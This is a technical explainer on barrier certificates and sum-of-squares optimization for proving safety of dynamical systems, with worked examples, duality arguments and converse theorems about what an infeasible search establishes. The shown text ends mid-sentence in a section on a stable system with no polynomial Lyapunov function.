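# What an infeasible safety certificate tells you and what to do next

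## How a computer searches for a proof of safety

A safety certificate is a mathematical function whose existence proves that a system never reaches a bad state. Engineers look for certificates when they can describe a system's behaviour with equations and a failure could do serious harm, as in air traffic control, autonomous vehicles or life support. A certificate covers all of the system's trajectories at once. Simulation follows one trajectory at a time and may miss the bad ones, because a system with continuous states has infinitely many (Prajna, 2005, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*).

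Computers find safety certificates by optimization. An engineer chooses a template, which is a family of candidate functions such as all polynomials of degree at most 4, and a solver searches it for a function that meets the conditions for a proof. If the solver finds one, the system is proved safe. If no function in the template can meet the conditions, the search problem is infeasible. What the engineer learns from infeasibility is much less obvious and depends on how the search works.

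### Barrier conditions

A dynamical system is a rule for how a state changes over time. The state x is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, and the rule is a differential equation x′ = f(x), where x′ is the rate of change of x. To pose a safety question, we also choose a set X of states to consider, a starting set and an unsafe set. The system is safe if no trajectory that begins in the starting set and stays within X ever enters the unsafe set.

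Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed in 2004 to settle such questions with a barrier certificate. This is a differentiable function B of the state such that

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state,
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state,
- ∇B(x)·f(x) ≤ 0 at every state in X.

By the chain rule, ∇B·f is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. Computing it from f doesn't require solving the differential equation, which helps because most nonlinear equations have no closed-form solution.

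*On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Rantzer, 2005) proves by contradiction that these conditions imply safety. Suppose some trajectory goes from a starting state at time 0 to an unsafe state at time T without leaving X. B never rises along the trajectory, so its value at time T is at most its value at time 0, which is at most zero. But B is positive at every unsafe state, so no such trajectory exists.

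A weaker condition, which limits B's rate of change only at the border where B = 0, does not always keep B from becoming positive. Prajna and Jadbabaie's main theorem used such a condition, requiring ∇B·f ≤ 0 only at states with B(x) = 0. That version is not sound, meaning that it can certify an unsafe system as safe. For example, suppose x′ = 1, so that x moves steadily to the right, with starting set [−2, −1], unsafe set [1, 2] and B = x³. The only border state is x = 0, where the rate of change 3x² is zero, so the condition holds, but every trajectory from the starting set enters the unsafe set. Prajna's thesis, a year later, repairs the argument by requiring a strictly negative rate at the border.

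The border version is still harder to use in computation because its barrier certificates need not form a convex set. The states at which its condition applies change with B. The three conditions listed above are more demanding, but the average of two barrier certificates that satisfy them also satisfies them. These certificates therefore form a convex set, which a computer can search directly.

### Lyapunov functions

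The main idea behind barrier certificates comes from Lyapunov functions, a much older tool for proving stability. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) introduces them with a damped pendulum. The pendulum's angle follows no simple formula, but its total energy changes at the rate −bω², where b > 0 is the damping and ω is the angular speed. The energy therefore never rises, and the pendulum must eventually settle. A Lyapunov function V generalizes this energy. It is zero at a resting point, and everywhere else it is positive and its rate of change ∇V·f is negative. If V also grows without bound far from the resting point, every trajectory converges to that point.

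A Lyapunov function can also give a safe region. Tedrake's example is x′ = −x + x³ with V = x²/2, whose rate of change is −x² + x⁴. This is negative when x is strictly between −1 and 1, except at x = 0. V is below 1/2 on the same interval, so a trajectory that starts there never leaves, while one that starts beyond 1 goes to infinity. More generally, suppose V decreases along trajectories throughout X, every starting state has V ≤ ρ and every unsafe state has V > ρ. Then B = V − ρ is a barrier certificate. The converse does not hold, because a barrier certificate needs no resting point and may stay constant along a trajectory, so its conditions are often easier to meet.

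### Linear and semidefinite programs

The search is simplest when the system has finitely many states. Prajna and Rantzer use a graph with four, where state 1 is the start and state 4 is unsafe. Let the possible transitions run from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 2. A barrier certificate is then four numbers, one for each state, that satisfy B₄ > B₁ and do not increase along any transition, so B₂ ≤ B₁, B₃ ≤ B₂ and B₂ ≤ B₄. Setting B₄ = 1 and the rest to 0 works. Finding numbers that satisfy linear inequalities, usually while maximizing some linear quantity (here B₄ − B₁), is called a linear program. If the last transition instead runs from 2 to 4, the inequalities force B₄ ≤ B₂ ≤ B₁, which contradicts B₄ > B₁. No certificate exists in that case because the system can reach the unsafe state by going from 1 through 2 to 4.

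A continuous state takes infinitely many values, so the engineer cannot give B a separate unknown at each one. Instead, the engineer writes B as a weighted sum of fixed functions, such as all monomials up to some degree, and the unknowns are the weights. The barrier conditions at any single state are still linear in those weights, but there are infinitely many states to check.

A semidefinite program can impose infinitely many linear inequalities at once. A symmetric matrix Q is positive semidefinite if zᵀQz ≥ 0 for every vector z. Vandenberghe and Boyd (1996), in *Semidefinite Programming*, define a semidefinite program as minimizing a linear function of variables x₁, …, xₘ, subject to the matrix F₀ + x₁F₁ + … + xₘFₘ being positive semidefinite. Each vector z gives one linear inequality in the variables xᵢ. Linear programs are the special case in which all the matrices are diagonal. A feasibility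 problem has no objective, and the task is only to find a point that satisfies the constraints.

Both kinds of program are convex, which means that if two points satisfy the constraints, so does every point on the line between them. A solver that improves its position step by step therefore cannot get stuck at a point that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Vandenberghe and Boyd report that interior-point methods, the standard algorithms, typically finish in 5 to 50 iterations, and that the worst-case effort grows only polynomially with problem size. Because the programs are convex, a solver can also often use duality to prove that the constraints are infeasible.

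### From "never negative" to "sum of squares"

If f and B are polynomials, each barrier condition requires some polynomial to be never negative on some set. Testing this exactly is hard even without the restriction to a set. *The sum-of-squares hierarchy and the proofs-to-algorithms paradigm* (University of Washington lecture notes, 2025) describes the general problem as NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

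The usual way round this is to demand something stronger that a computer can check. A polynomial p is a sum of squares (SOS) if p = q₁² + … + qₖ² for some polynomials q₁, …, qₖ. Squares are never negative, so neither is p. Moreover, p is a sum of squares exactly when

p(x) = Z(x)ᵀ Q Z(x)

for some positive semidefinite matrix Q, where Z(x) lists the monomials up to half the degree of p. Any positive semidefinite Q factors as LᵀL, which turns the right-hand side into the squared length of the vector LZ(x), and that is a sum of squares. Matching the coefficients of p on the two sides gives linear equations in the entries of Q. The hunt for squares has become a semidefinite program. It remains one when the coefficients of p depend linearly on the unknown weights of B, so the solver can look for B and for the proof that B is valid in the same run. The software toolbox that Papachristodoulou,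 Prajna and colleagues (2013), in *SOSTOOLS*, document carries out this translation automatically.

The sum-of-squares condition is stricter than the condition it replaces, because some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. Papachristodoulou and colleagues recall Hilbert's result that the two conditions coincide only for polynomials in one variable, quadratics in any number of variables, and quartics in two. The matrix Q also grows quickly with the degree of p. For ten state variables, it has 66 rows when p has degree 4 and 1,001 when p has degree 8. Problems of a useful size can still be solved. Prajna cites a successful application to a NASA life-support system with ten continuous variables and six discrete modes.

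A barrier certificate B has to be positive on the unsafe set, not everywhere, and requiring B to be a sum of squares globally would rule out every useful B. Suppose a region consists of the states where some polynomial g is at least zero. To prove that a polynomial p is at least zero on that region, the computer searches for another polynomial λ, called the multiplier, such that both λ and p − λg are sums of squares. Inside the region, p ≥ λg ≥ 0. Outside it, g is negative, so −λg is at least zero and can offset a negative p. Control engineers call this method the S-procedure.

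Prajna's algorithm applies it to all the conditions. Writing g₀, gᵤ and g_X for the polynomials that describe the starting set, the unsafe set and X, the solver looks for B and for sum-of-squares multipliers that make

- −B − λ₀g₀,
- B − ε − λᵤgᵤ,
- −∇B·f − λ_X g_X

sums of squares, where the small constant ε > 0 guarantees that B is strictly positive on the unsafe set. The same reasoning carries over to random systems. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) uses it to bound the probability that a system leaves a given set within a fixed time.

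This works because no unknown multiplies another. In the border version of the conditions, however, an unknown multiplier multiplies B, which is also unknown. Prajna therefore alternates between fixing the multiplier to search for B and fixing B to search for the multiplier. Each step is convex, but the whole problem is not, so the procedure may stop at a suboptimal answer.

### A worked example

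Suppose the system is x′ = −x, so every trajectory shrinks towards zero. The starting set is [−1, 1], the unsafe set is [1.5, 2] and X is the whole line. The template is all polynomials of degree at most 2, so B = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x².

The rate-of-change condition uses −∇B·f = c₁x + 2c₂x², so with Z = (1, x) the matrix Q has rows (0, c₁/2) and (c₁/2, 2c₂). Q must be positive semidefinite, and a positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has zeros along that whole row, so c₁ = 0 and c₂ ≥ 0. B is then largest at the ends of the starting set, which requires c₀ + c₂ ≤ 0, and smallest on the unsafe set at 1.5, which requires c₀ + 2.25c₂ > 0. The certificates in this template are therefore exactly those with c₁ = 0, c₂ > 0 and −2.25c₂ < c₀ ≤ −c₂, which form a wedge in the plane of c₀ and c₂.

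The choice c₂ = 1, c₀ = −1 gives B = x² − 1, whose derivative along the motion is −2x². For the starting set, take g₀ = 1 − x² and the constant multiplier 1, which leaves −B − g₀ = 0, trivially a sum of squares. The unsafe set takes slightly more work. Let h = (x − 1.5)(2 − x), which is at least zero exactly on [1.5, 2], and let ε = 0.5. On its own B − 0.5 = x² − 1.5 is not a sum of squares, since it is negative at x = 0. With the multiplier 2,

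B − 0.5 = (3x² − 7x + 4.5) + 2h.

The bracket equals 3(x − 7/6)² + 5/12, so it is positive everywhere. In matrix form, Q has rows (4.5, −3.5) and (−3.5, 3). Its diagonal entries are positive, and so is its determinant, 1.25. Since h ≥ 0 on the unsafe set, B is greater than 0.5 there, and the system is safe. Anyone can confirm the identity by multiplying it out, without trusting the solver that produced it.

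Small changes to the search can make it fail. If the engineer fixes the multiplier at 1 instead of 2, the bracket becomes 2x² − 3.5x + 1.5, which is negative between 0.75 and 1, so the proof fails even though B is as valid as before. Any constant multiplier from about 1.05 to about 22.95 would have worked. If the engineer restricts the template to straight lines, then c₂ = 0, the condition on the rate of change again forces c₁ = 0, and only constants remain. No constant is both at most zero and greater than zero, so the search is infeasible even though the system clearly never leaves [−1, 1].

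### What success and failure establish

One valid function proves that the system is safe, however the solver found it, but a failed search has tested only one family of functions, with multipliers of one chosen degree and one version of the conditions. Dai, Gan and colleagues (2013) point out in *Barrier Certificates Revisited* that failing to find a polynomial barrier certificate does not show that the safety property is false.

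Searches can fail often even when every system is safe. In *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, Ren and Zhao (2026) built 1,000 test systems by drawing a random polynomial B and then constructing dynamics under which B cannot rise, so every system had a certificate. PENBMI, an established solver for the non-convex form of the problem, had up to an hour per system and found a certificate for 36.4% of them, and for only 27.2% of those with five state variables. Ren and Zhao also trained a small language model to propose candidates, which a sum-of-squares check then accepted or rejected, and this method found certificates for 61.0% of the systems. All 636 systems on which PENBMI failed were safe, so its failures were not signs of danger. Because the benchmark contains no unsafe systems, it can't be used to measure how much more often a search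 fails on them.

Even when the search succeeds, the certificate is a theorem about the model, with its stated dynamics and sets, and it applies to the physical system only as far as the model does. An example is Tedrake's cubic equation with an uncertain coefficient α, x′ = −x + αx³. For α = 1, the function V = x²/2 proves that a trajectory starting at 0.9 returns to zero. If the true value is α = 1.5, the same trajectory runs off to infinity, even though the proof for α = 1 is correct. An engineer who knows only that α lies between 0.75 and 1.5 can require V to fall for every value in that range, which shrinks the guaranteed region to |x| < 0.816.

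In practice, the search ends in one of four ways. The solver may return a certificate or report that the problem is infeasible. It may stop because numerical problems keep it from reaching either answer with the required accuracy. Or it may run out of time, as PENBMI could at Ren and Zhao's one-hour limit.

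## What infeasibility proves, and about what

Every infeasible linear program has a short proof of infeasibility that anyone can check by hand. When the program is a search for a safety certificate, the proof may describe a real route from a starting state to an unsafe one, or it may describe something that no trajectory of the system does. In the second case, the system can still be safe.

### Farkas' lemma

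We can write a list of linear inequalities as Ax ≤ b, where x holds the unknowns. An inequality stays true when we multiply it by a nonnegative number, and the sum of true inequalities is true. Suppose some weights y ≥ 0 make the left-hand sides cancel, so that yᵀA = 0, while yᵀb is negative. Any solution x would then give 0 = yᵀAx ≤ yᵀb < 0, which is impossible, so the inequalities have no solution.

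Farkas' lemma states that such weights exist whenever the inequalities have no solution. Exactly one of the following is true:

- some x satisfies Ax ≤ b,
- some y ≥ 0 satisfies yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

One proof eliminates the unknowns one at a time. Each inequality that contains x₁ gives either an upper or a lower bound on x₁ in terms of the other unknowns. The proof replaces these inequalities with the requirement that every lower bound be at most every upper bound. The new list has one fewer unknown and has a solution exactly when the old list did, and each of its inequalities is a sum of old ones with nonnegative weights. After the last unknown is eliminated, only statements of the form 0 ≤ c remain. If every c is at least zero, working backwards gives a solution. If some c is negative, the weights on the original inequalities that produced it are y.

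The vector y is the dual solution. Checking it takes one matrix multiplication, so nobody has to trust the solver that found it. Semidefinite programs also have dual solutions, but some infeasible semidefinite programs lack a simple proof of this kind.

### A flow that is a path

Take the four-node graph with transitions from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 2 to 4, where node 1 is the start and node 4 is unsafe. We can multiply a certificate by any positive number, so the requirement B₄ > B₁ may as well be B₄ − B₁ ≥ 1. The inequalities are

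- B₂ − B₁ ≤ 0,
- B₃ − B₂ ≤ 0,
- B₄ − B₂ ≤ 0,
- B₁ − B₄ ≤ −1.

If the three transitions have weights ρ₁₂, ρ₂₃ and ρ₂₄ and the last inequality has weight 1, the left-hand sides cancel only if the total coefficient of each B is zero. This means ρ₁₂ = 1 for B₁, ρ₂₃ = 0 for B₃ and ρ₂₄ = 1 for B₄. These values also satisfy the condition for B₂, ρ₁₂ = ρ₂₃ + ρ₂₄, so they are the only dual solution, and the weighted sum is 0 ≤ −1.

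Prajna and Rantzer interpret each weight as the amount of material flowing along a transition. One unit enters the graph at node 1 and one unit leaves at node 4, and at every node the amount arriving equals the amount departing. The nonzero weights trace the path 1→2→4, which is how the system becomes unsafe.

The same holds on any finite graph where the certificate's value can be chosen freely at each node. No flow leaves the set of nodes reachable from the start along transitions with positive flow. One unit enters this set at the start, so it must drain inside the set. The only drain is the unsafe node, so a path leads there from the start. On a finite graph, the absence of a certificate therefore proves that the system is unsafe. Prajna and Rantzer note that if the linear program also minimizes the total flow, its solution gives a shortest path.

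### A flow that is not a path

Reversing the last transition, so that it runs from 4 to 2, gives the safe graph from the previous section, which has a certificate. But suppose the engineer searches only the template Bᵢ = a + b·i, in which the values lie on a straight line.

The transitions from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 both require b ≤ 0, and the transition from 4 to 2 requires −2b ≤ 0. The last requirement, B₄ − B₁ ≥ 1, becomes 3b ≥ 1, which contradicts b ≤ 0, so the search is infeasible. One dual solution gives weight 3 to the transition from 1 to 2, weight 1 to the last requirement, written as −3b ≤ −1, and zero to the other two transitions. The weighted left-hand sides add up to 3b + (−3b) = 0, while the right-hand sides add up to −1.

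Three units travel from node 1 to node 2 and pile up there, and nothing arrives at node 4, so this makes no sense as a flow. It is still a correct proof of infeasibility, because the template has only two unknowns and each imposes only one condition on the flow. The condition for a is that the amount entering at the start equals the amount leaving at the unsafe node, which is true by construction. The condition for b is that the increases in node number, added up over all units, total 4 − 1 = 3, and three units that each go from node 1 to node 2 satisfy it. If the template had a free value at every node, the flow would have to balance at every node, and this one doesn't.

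These numbers are pseudo-moments. They satisfy a finite set of conditions that averages over a real trajectory would satisfy, but they need not come from any trajectory.

A richer template adds tests. If Bᵢ = a + b·i + c·i², the squares of the node numbers must also rise by the right amount, which is 16 − 1 = 15. Three units from 1 to 2 raise them by only 3 × 3 = 9, so that flow no longer works. Three units from 2 to 3, however, raise the node numbers by 3 and their squares by 3 × 5 = 15. They pass every test, and the search is still infeasible. Adding a cubic term finally settles it. The cubes would have to rise by 63, and the flow from 2 to 3 raises them by 57. No other flow passes either, and the solver can find

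Bᵢ = (i − 1)(i − 2)(i − 3)/6,

which is 1 at node 4 and 0 at the other nodes. An engineer who had stopped at degree 2 would have held two correct proofs of infeasibility for a system in which nothing can ever reach the unsafe state.

### Measures instead of flows

In a system with continuous states there are no separate transitions to carry a flow. A measure takes their place, which is a rule that assigns an amount to each part of the state space. Consider a trajectory that runs from a starting state x(0) to an unsafe state x(T). Let ψ₀ be one unit of mass at x(0), let ψᵤ be one unit at x(T), and let ρ assign to each region the time that the trajectory spends there. Every differentiable function φ then satisfies

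∫φ dψᵤ − ∫φ dψ₀ = ∫∇φ·f dρ,

because both sides are the total change in φ along the trajectory. Control theorists call ρ an occupation measure.

This equation is the continuous version of the balance at each node. If measures ψ₀ on the starting set, ψᵤ on the unsafe set and ρ on X satisfy it for every φ, no barrier certificate exists. If there were a certificate B, substituting it for φ would make the left side positive, because B is positive on the unsafe set and at most zero on the starting set, but the right side would be at most zero.

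A solver imposes the equation only for functions in the template. In the previous section's example, x′ = −x with starting set [−1, 1] and unsafe set [1.5, 2], a dual solution exists if the template contains only straight lines. It puts ψ₀ at 1 and ψᵤ at 1.5, and lets ρ be one unit of time at x = −0.5. The system moves right at speed 0.5 there, which matches the required rise from 1 to 1.5. The equation therefore holds for φ = 1 and φ = x, even though the time is spent at −0.5 rather than between 1 and 1.5, and no trajectory goes from 1 to 1.5. It fails for φ = x², because x² would have to rise by 1.25 but falls at the rate 0.5 at x = −0.5. The function x² − 1 is a certificate because x² never rises along any trajectory.

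A sum-of-squares search weakens the dual further. The solver replaces the measure with a finite list of numbers, called pseudo-moments, that stand for the averages of monomials such as x, x² and x³. It checks that these numbers give every squared polynomial of low degree an average of at least zero. The averages from any real measure pass this check, but so do some lists that match no measure. Even when the pseudo-moments match a measure, that measure may not correspond to any trajectory. Extracting a real trajectory, when there is one, takes further work.

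### When the absence of a certificate proves danger

If the engineer could search all continuously differentiable functions, a failure would usually mean that the system is unsafe. Prajna and Rantzer proved this in 2005. Their theorem assumes that f is continuously differentiable and that X, the starting set and the unsafe set are compact (closed and bounded). It also assumes that some function B̃ strictly decreases along the motion everywhere in X (∇B̃·f < 0). Under these conditions, if no barrier certificate exists, some trajectory goes from the starting set to the unsafe set without leaving X.

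The proof follows the argument for the graph, but uses the Hahn–Banach theorem, which separates convex sets in spaces of functions, instead of Farkas' lemma. If no certificate exists, the theorem gives measures ψ₀, ψᵤ and ρ that are not all zero and satisfy the balance equation for every φ. Setting φ = 1 shows that ψ₀ and ψᵤ have the same total mass.

If this mass is positive, we can scale it to 1. Let Z be the set of all states that trajectories from the starting set can reach. (Prajna and Rantzer use slightly larger sets and take a limit.) Trajectories never leave Z, and ψ₀ keeps adding mass to it. If Z contained no unsafe state, no mass would be removed and the amount in Z would grow, which is impossible because ρ does not change with time. Hence some trajectory reaches the unsafe set.

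The function B̃ rules out a mass of zero, the case where ψ₀ and ψᵤ vanish and ρ satisfies ∫∇φ·f dρ = 0 for every φ. One such ρ is a unit of mass at an equilibrium, a state where f = 0. Another is time spread along a periodic orbit, where every φ returns to its old value after each lap. These measures don't connect the starting set to anything, so they are not evidence of danger. They cannot occur if B̃ exists, because ∇B̃·f is negative throughout X, and its integral against a nonzero ρ would therefore be negative instead of zero.

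The theorem therefore never applies when X contains an equilibrium or a periodic orbit. Prajna and Rantzer show that a suitable B̃ does exist if every trajectory leaves a neighbourhood of X within some fixed time. But many controllers are designed to bring a system to rest, and those systems don't meet this condition. One remedy is to drop the rate-of-change condition in a small region around the equilibrium. This is sound if the region touches neither the starting set nor the unsafe set, and if trajectories either never leave it or never enter it. If a system settles to the origin from everywhere and has a Lyapunov function V, the rate-of-change condition only needs to hold where V is between the smallest and largest values it takes on the two sets. If neither set contains the origin, a certificate of this kind exists exactly when the system is safe.

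A system the theorem doesn't cover may still have an ordinary certificate. *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (Maghenem and Sanfelice, 2022) gives the example x₁′ = −x₁ − 10x₂, x₂′ = x₁, with the unit disc as the starting set and x₂ ≥ 2 as the unsafe set. The origin is an equilibrium, so no B̃ exists on a region that contains it. But B = x₁²/10 + x₂² − 1 is a certificate, because it is at most zero on the disc, is at least 3 on the unsafe set, and never increases along trajectories, where its rate of change is −x₁²/5.

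Equilibria also stop mattering if the question covers only a finite time and the certificate may depend on time. In *Bounding extreme events in nonlinear dynamics using convex optimization*, Fantuzzi and Goluskin (2019) bound the largest value that a quantity Φ takes along trajectories up to a time T. They use a function V(t, x) that never increases along trajectories and is never below Φ, so the largest starting value of V is an upper bound. Such bounds can get arbitrarily close to the true maximum if the starting set is compact, trajectories stay in a compact region until T, and nearby trajectories exist for slightly longer.

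We can apply this result to safety up to time T. Let Φ be minus the distance to the unsafe set, which we take to be closed. If the system is safe until T, the maximum of Φ is some negative number −m, and some V proves the bound −m/2. This V is at most −m/2 at the start and at least zero on the unsafe set, so V + m/4 is a time-dependent barrier certificate. Under these conditions, the absence of any such certificate proves that some trajectory reaches the unsafe set by time T.

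### Safe systems with no certificate

Without a deadline, a safe system can have no certificate. Fantuzzi and Goluskin's equation x′ = x² − x³ has equilibria at 0 and 1. Let [−1, 0] be the starting set, [0.5, 1] the unsafe set and X = [−1, 1]. The system is safe because trajectories that start in [−1, 0] never pass 0. But a trajectory that starts just to the right of 0 eventually passes 0.5. Since B cannot rise along a trajectory, B just to the right of 0 is at least B(0.5), which is positive. By continuity, B(0) is also at least B(0.5). But 0 is a starting state, where B must be at most zero, so no continuous function can be a certificate.

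Maghenem and Sanfelice found a system in the plane with the same defect. In polar coordinates it is

r′ = r² sin²(1/r), θ′ = 1,

and the origin is an equilibrium. The starting set is the origin alone and every other state is unsafe. This is safe, because a trajectory that starts at an equilibrium stays there. The circles of radius 1/π, 1/(2π), 1/(3π) and so on are periodic orbits that shrink towards the origin, and between neighbouring circles every trajectory spirals outwards from the smaller to the larger. Suppose B is continuous and never rises along the motion. Its value on each circle is then at most its value on the next smaller one, and so at most its value on circles as small as we like. By continuity, B on every circle is at most B at the origin, which is at most zero. But the circles are unsafe, so B should be positive on them.

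A function that also depends on time can certify this system. Let B(t, x) be how far the state was from the origin t units of time before it reached x. B is zero at the origin, positive everywhere else, and constant along every trajectory. Maghenem and Sanfelice prove that every safe system has a time-varying barrier function if f is locally Lipschitz (it changes at a bounded rate near each state), solutions exist for all time, and the starting set is closed.

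That doesn't make them easy to find. Their construction runs trajectories backwards, and certificates were meant to avoid computing trajectories. B also has to be positive at an unsafe state but may shrink towards zero over time. For x′ = x² − x³ it must shrink, because Fantuzzi and Goluskin's argument rules out any time-dependent function that stays above a fixed positive number at 0.5. A numerical search normally requires B to stay above such a number on the whole unsafe set.

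Both systems are only barely safe. An arbitrarily small push to the right carries the state of x′ = x² − x³ past 0, and in the planar example any push moves the state off the origin. A system is robustly safe if, for some ε > 0, it stays safe even when a disturbance of size up to ε is added to f at every moment. Ratschan (2017) proved in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* that every robustly safe system with smooth f has a barrier certificate if the closures of the starting and unsafe sets are disjoint and the set of safe states is bounded. Under these conditions, a safe system that has no barrier certificate is therefore not robustly safe.

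He starts from the set of states that the disturbed system can reach. An undisturbed trajectory can cross the boundary of this set only once, and only inwards, since otherwise a small disturbance could steer it out. Near the boundary, the time until the trajectory crosses (negative after the crossing) is a continuous function that falls at rate 1 along the trajectory. Smoothing this function gives the certificate.

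The contrapositive is the useful form for an engineer. If no certificate of any kind exists, and Ratschan's other conditions hold, then for every ε > 0 some disturbance of size at most ε can drive the system from a starting state to an unsafe one. The exact model may still be safe, but no physical system follows its model exactly, so such safety has little practical value.

Ratschan's certificate must fall where it is zero, whereas the convex search requires that B rise nowhere in X. If X is compact and all smooth functions are allowed, we can turn any certificate of Ratschan's kind into one that rises nowhere. Suppose β falls strictly wherever β = 0. By compactness, it also falls wherever |β| is below some small η. Let B = h(β), where h is smooth, never decreases, keeps the sign of its argument, and is constant above η and constant below −η. Then B has the same sign as β and rises nowhere,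 because β falls where |β| < η and h is constant elsewhere. A template of low-degree polynomials does not allow this flattening, so the convex conditions can be much more restrictive in computation than in theory.

Later work refines the theorem. Liu (2022), in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions*, builds the certificate from a Lyapunov function for the set that the disturbed system can reach. If the system is safe under disturbances of size δ, the certificate remains valid under every disturbance of size δ′ < δ. Liu also found a gap in Ratschan's assumptions. For x′ = −x with starting set [−0.1, 0.1] and disturbances of up to 0.2, the state can come arbitrarily close to 0.2 but never reach it. An unsafe set that begins at 0.2 therefore touches the closure of the reachable set, a case that Ratschan's proof tacitly excludes. In this example, a slightly smaller disturbance avoids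 the problem. Maghenem and Ghanbarpour (2022), in *A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions*, extend the equivalence to unbounded safe regions and to systems whose solutions are not unique. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) proves a similar result about reaching a target while avoiding danger, for random systems that move in discrete steps.

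These theorems all prove that a certificate exists, but none gives a practical way to compute it. Liu leaves open how far the Lyapunov construction can help compute it.

### From the solver's answer back to the system

The possible conclusions from a failed search, from strongest to weakest, are

1. the system is unsafe,
2. no certificate exists,
3. no certificate exists in the template,
4. no function in the template has a sum-of-squares proof of the chosen degree.

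Each statement implies the ones below it. When a solver correctly reports that a sum-of-squares program is infeasible, this proves only the last statement. A conclusion about the system requires a separate justification for each step up the list.

**From no proof to no certificate in the template.** A function may satisfy all the barrier conditions while the multipliers have too low a degree to prove it. Suppose a set of states is defined by constraints g₁ ≥ 0, …, gₘ ≥ 0, and one of them has the form N − ‖x‖² ≥ 0, which bounds the set. Then, by Putinar's theorem, every polynomial that is strictly positive on the set can be written as σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + … + σₘgₘ, where all the σ's are sums of squares. So if some B in the template satisfies every condition strictly, the search will succeed once the multipliers have a high enough degree. The theorem does not give that degree, and failure at one degree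 is no evidence about whether the next will succeed.

If a condition holds with no margin, a sum-of-squares proof of it may not exist at any degree. *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example x′ = x with starting set x³ ≥ 0, unsafe set x ≤ −1 and B = −x. The paper's conditions let B change at a rate of up to λB for a fixed λ, which still keeps B from rising above zero, and this B is valid with λ = 1. To prove that B is at most zero on the starting set, the solver would have to find sums of squares σ₀ and σ₁ such that x = σ₀ + x³σ₁. Setting x = 0 gives σ₀(0) = 0, and a sum of squares that vanishes at 0 has no term of degree below 2. The right-hand side therefore has no linear term, so it cannot equal x. Adding the constraint x² ≤ 1 would not help, for the same reason. Describing the same starting set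 as x ≥ 0 would help, because the equation becomes x = σ₀ + xσ₁, which holds with σ₀ = 0 and σ₁ = 1.

Equilibria cause a similar difficulty, because ∇B·f is zero there for every B, so the ordinary rate-of-change condition can never be strict. Wu and colleagues analyse a version in which each condition may fail by a small ε > 0. On bounded sets, every valid polynomial certificate passes this version for multipliers of some degree. But functions that are not certificates may pass too, so success no longer proves safety. With ε = 0, success does prove safety, but the search may miss valid certificates. They add that in most practical cases this search also finds every valid certificate, because sets typically meet the necessary side conditions.

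For a fixed template, quantifier elimination can also determine exactly whether any member of the template meets the conditions. It is an algebraic procedure for deciding statements about real polynomials. Its running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so it is practical only for small problems.

**From no certificate in the template to no certificate.** On a finite graph where every node has a free value, the template contains every function, so if it contains no certificate, none exists. For a continuous system, no template of bounded degree contains every function. The inference is then valid only if every degree has failed, and only under certain conditions. Suppose the sets are compact and Prajna and Rantzer's function B̃ exists. Any certificate B is then at least some m > 0 on the unsafe set. Subtracting m/2 from B and adding a small multiple of B̃ gives a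 function that satisfies all three conditions strictly. A polynomial close enough to this function in both value and gradient also satisfies them. If f and the sets are polynomial as well, Putinar's theorem supplies the sum-of-squares proof. Therefore, if such a system is safe, the search succeeds at some finite degree.

How much a single failure means depends on how fast the bounds improve with degree. Fantuzzi and Goluskin computed upper bounds on one coordinate of a two-variable system from a single starting state, where the true maximum is about 0.3006. The best bound from a function of degree 2 is 1, degree 4 gives 0.4138, and the degree 6 bound is correct to four decimal places. If the unsafe set were all states where this coordinate exceeds 0.35, their method would fail to prove the system safe at degrees 2 and 4 but succeed at degree 6.

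A margin plays the same role in random systems. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* proves that a sum-of-squares search succeeds at some polynomial degree if the probability of leaving the safe set within the time horizon is strictly below the required threshold for every starting state. The theorem assumes polynomial dynamics, suitable sets and noise that acts in every direction. It gives no guarantee if the probability equals the threshold for some starting state.

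Inferring that a system is unsafe because no certificate exists is valid on finite graphs, in regions where a strictly decreasing B̃ exists, and up to a deadline if the certificates are allowed to depend on time and the compactness conditions hold. Elsewhere, Ratschan's theorem supports the weaker conclusion that arbitrarily small disturbances can make the system unsafe.

An engineer rarely reaches this last step, because finitely many infeasible programs never show that every degree fails. Each program's dual solution rules out only that program's template, as the flows on the safe graph did for degrees 1 and 2. A better algorithm can't settle every case either, because the safety problem for systems that combine software with physical dynamics is undecidable in general, as Wu and colleagues note.

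## Safe systems on which the search fails

A sum-of-squares search can fail on a safe system for two reasons. The template may contain no certificate, in which case the engineer needs a richer family of functions. Or it may contain a certificate whose validity has no sum-of-squares proof, and then the engineer needs a stronger way to prove that a polynomial is never negative.

Researchers have studied both causes most closely for Lyapunov functions, so most of the examples below concern stability. The origin is globally asymptotically stable if every trajectory converges to it and trajectories that start near it stay near it. The usual search is for a polynomial V such that V and −V′ are both sums of squares, where V′ = ∇V·f is the rate of change of V.

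### A stable system with no polynomial Lyapunov function

Some stable systems defeat every polynomial template, whatever its degree. Ahmadi (2011), in *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis*, gives a very simple one:

x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y.

The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² proves that this system is stable. It is zero at the origin, positive everywhere else, and grows without bound far away. Its rate of change is

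V′ = 2x²(y − 1)/(1 + x²) − 2y² = −[x² + 2y² + x²y² + (x − xy)²]/(1 + x²),

which is negative except at the origin.

To see why no polynomial can do the same job, follow the trajectory that starts at (k, αk), for some k > 1 and α > 0. Since y shrinks like e^(−t), it reaches the value α at time ln k. Solving for x shows that by then x has reached e^(α(k−1)). With α = 1 and k = 10, the state travels from (10, 10) to about (8103, 1) in 2.3 units of time. A Lyapunov function has to be smaller at the end of this trip than at the beginning, so

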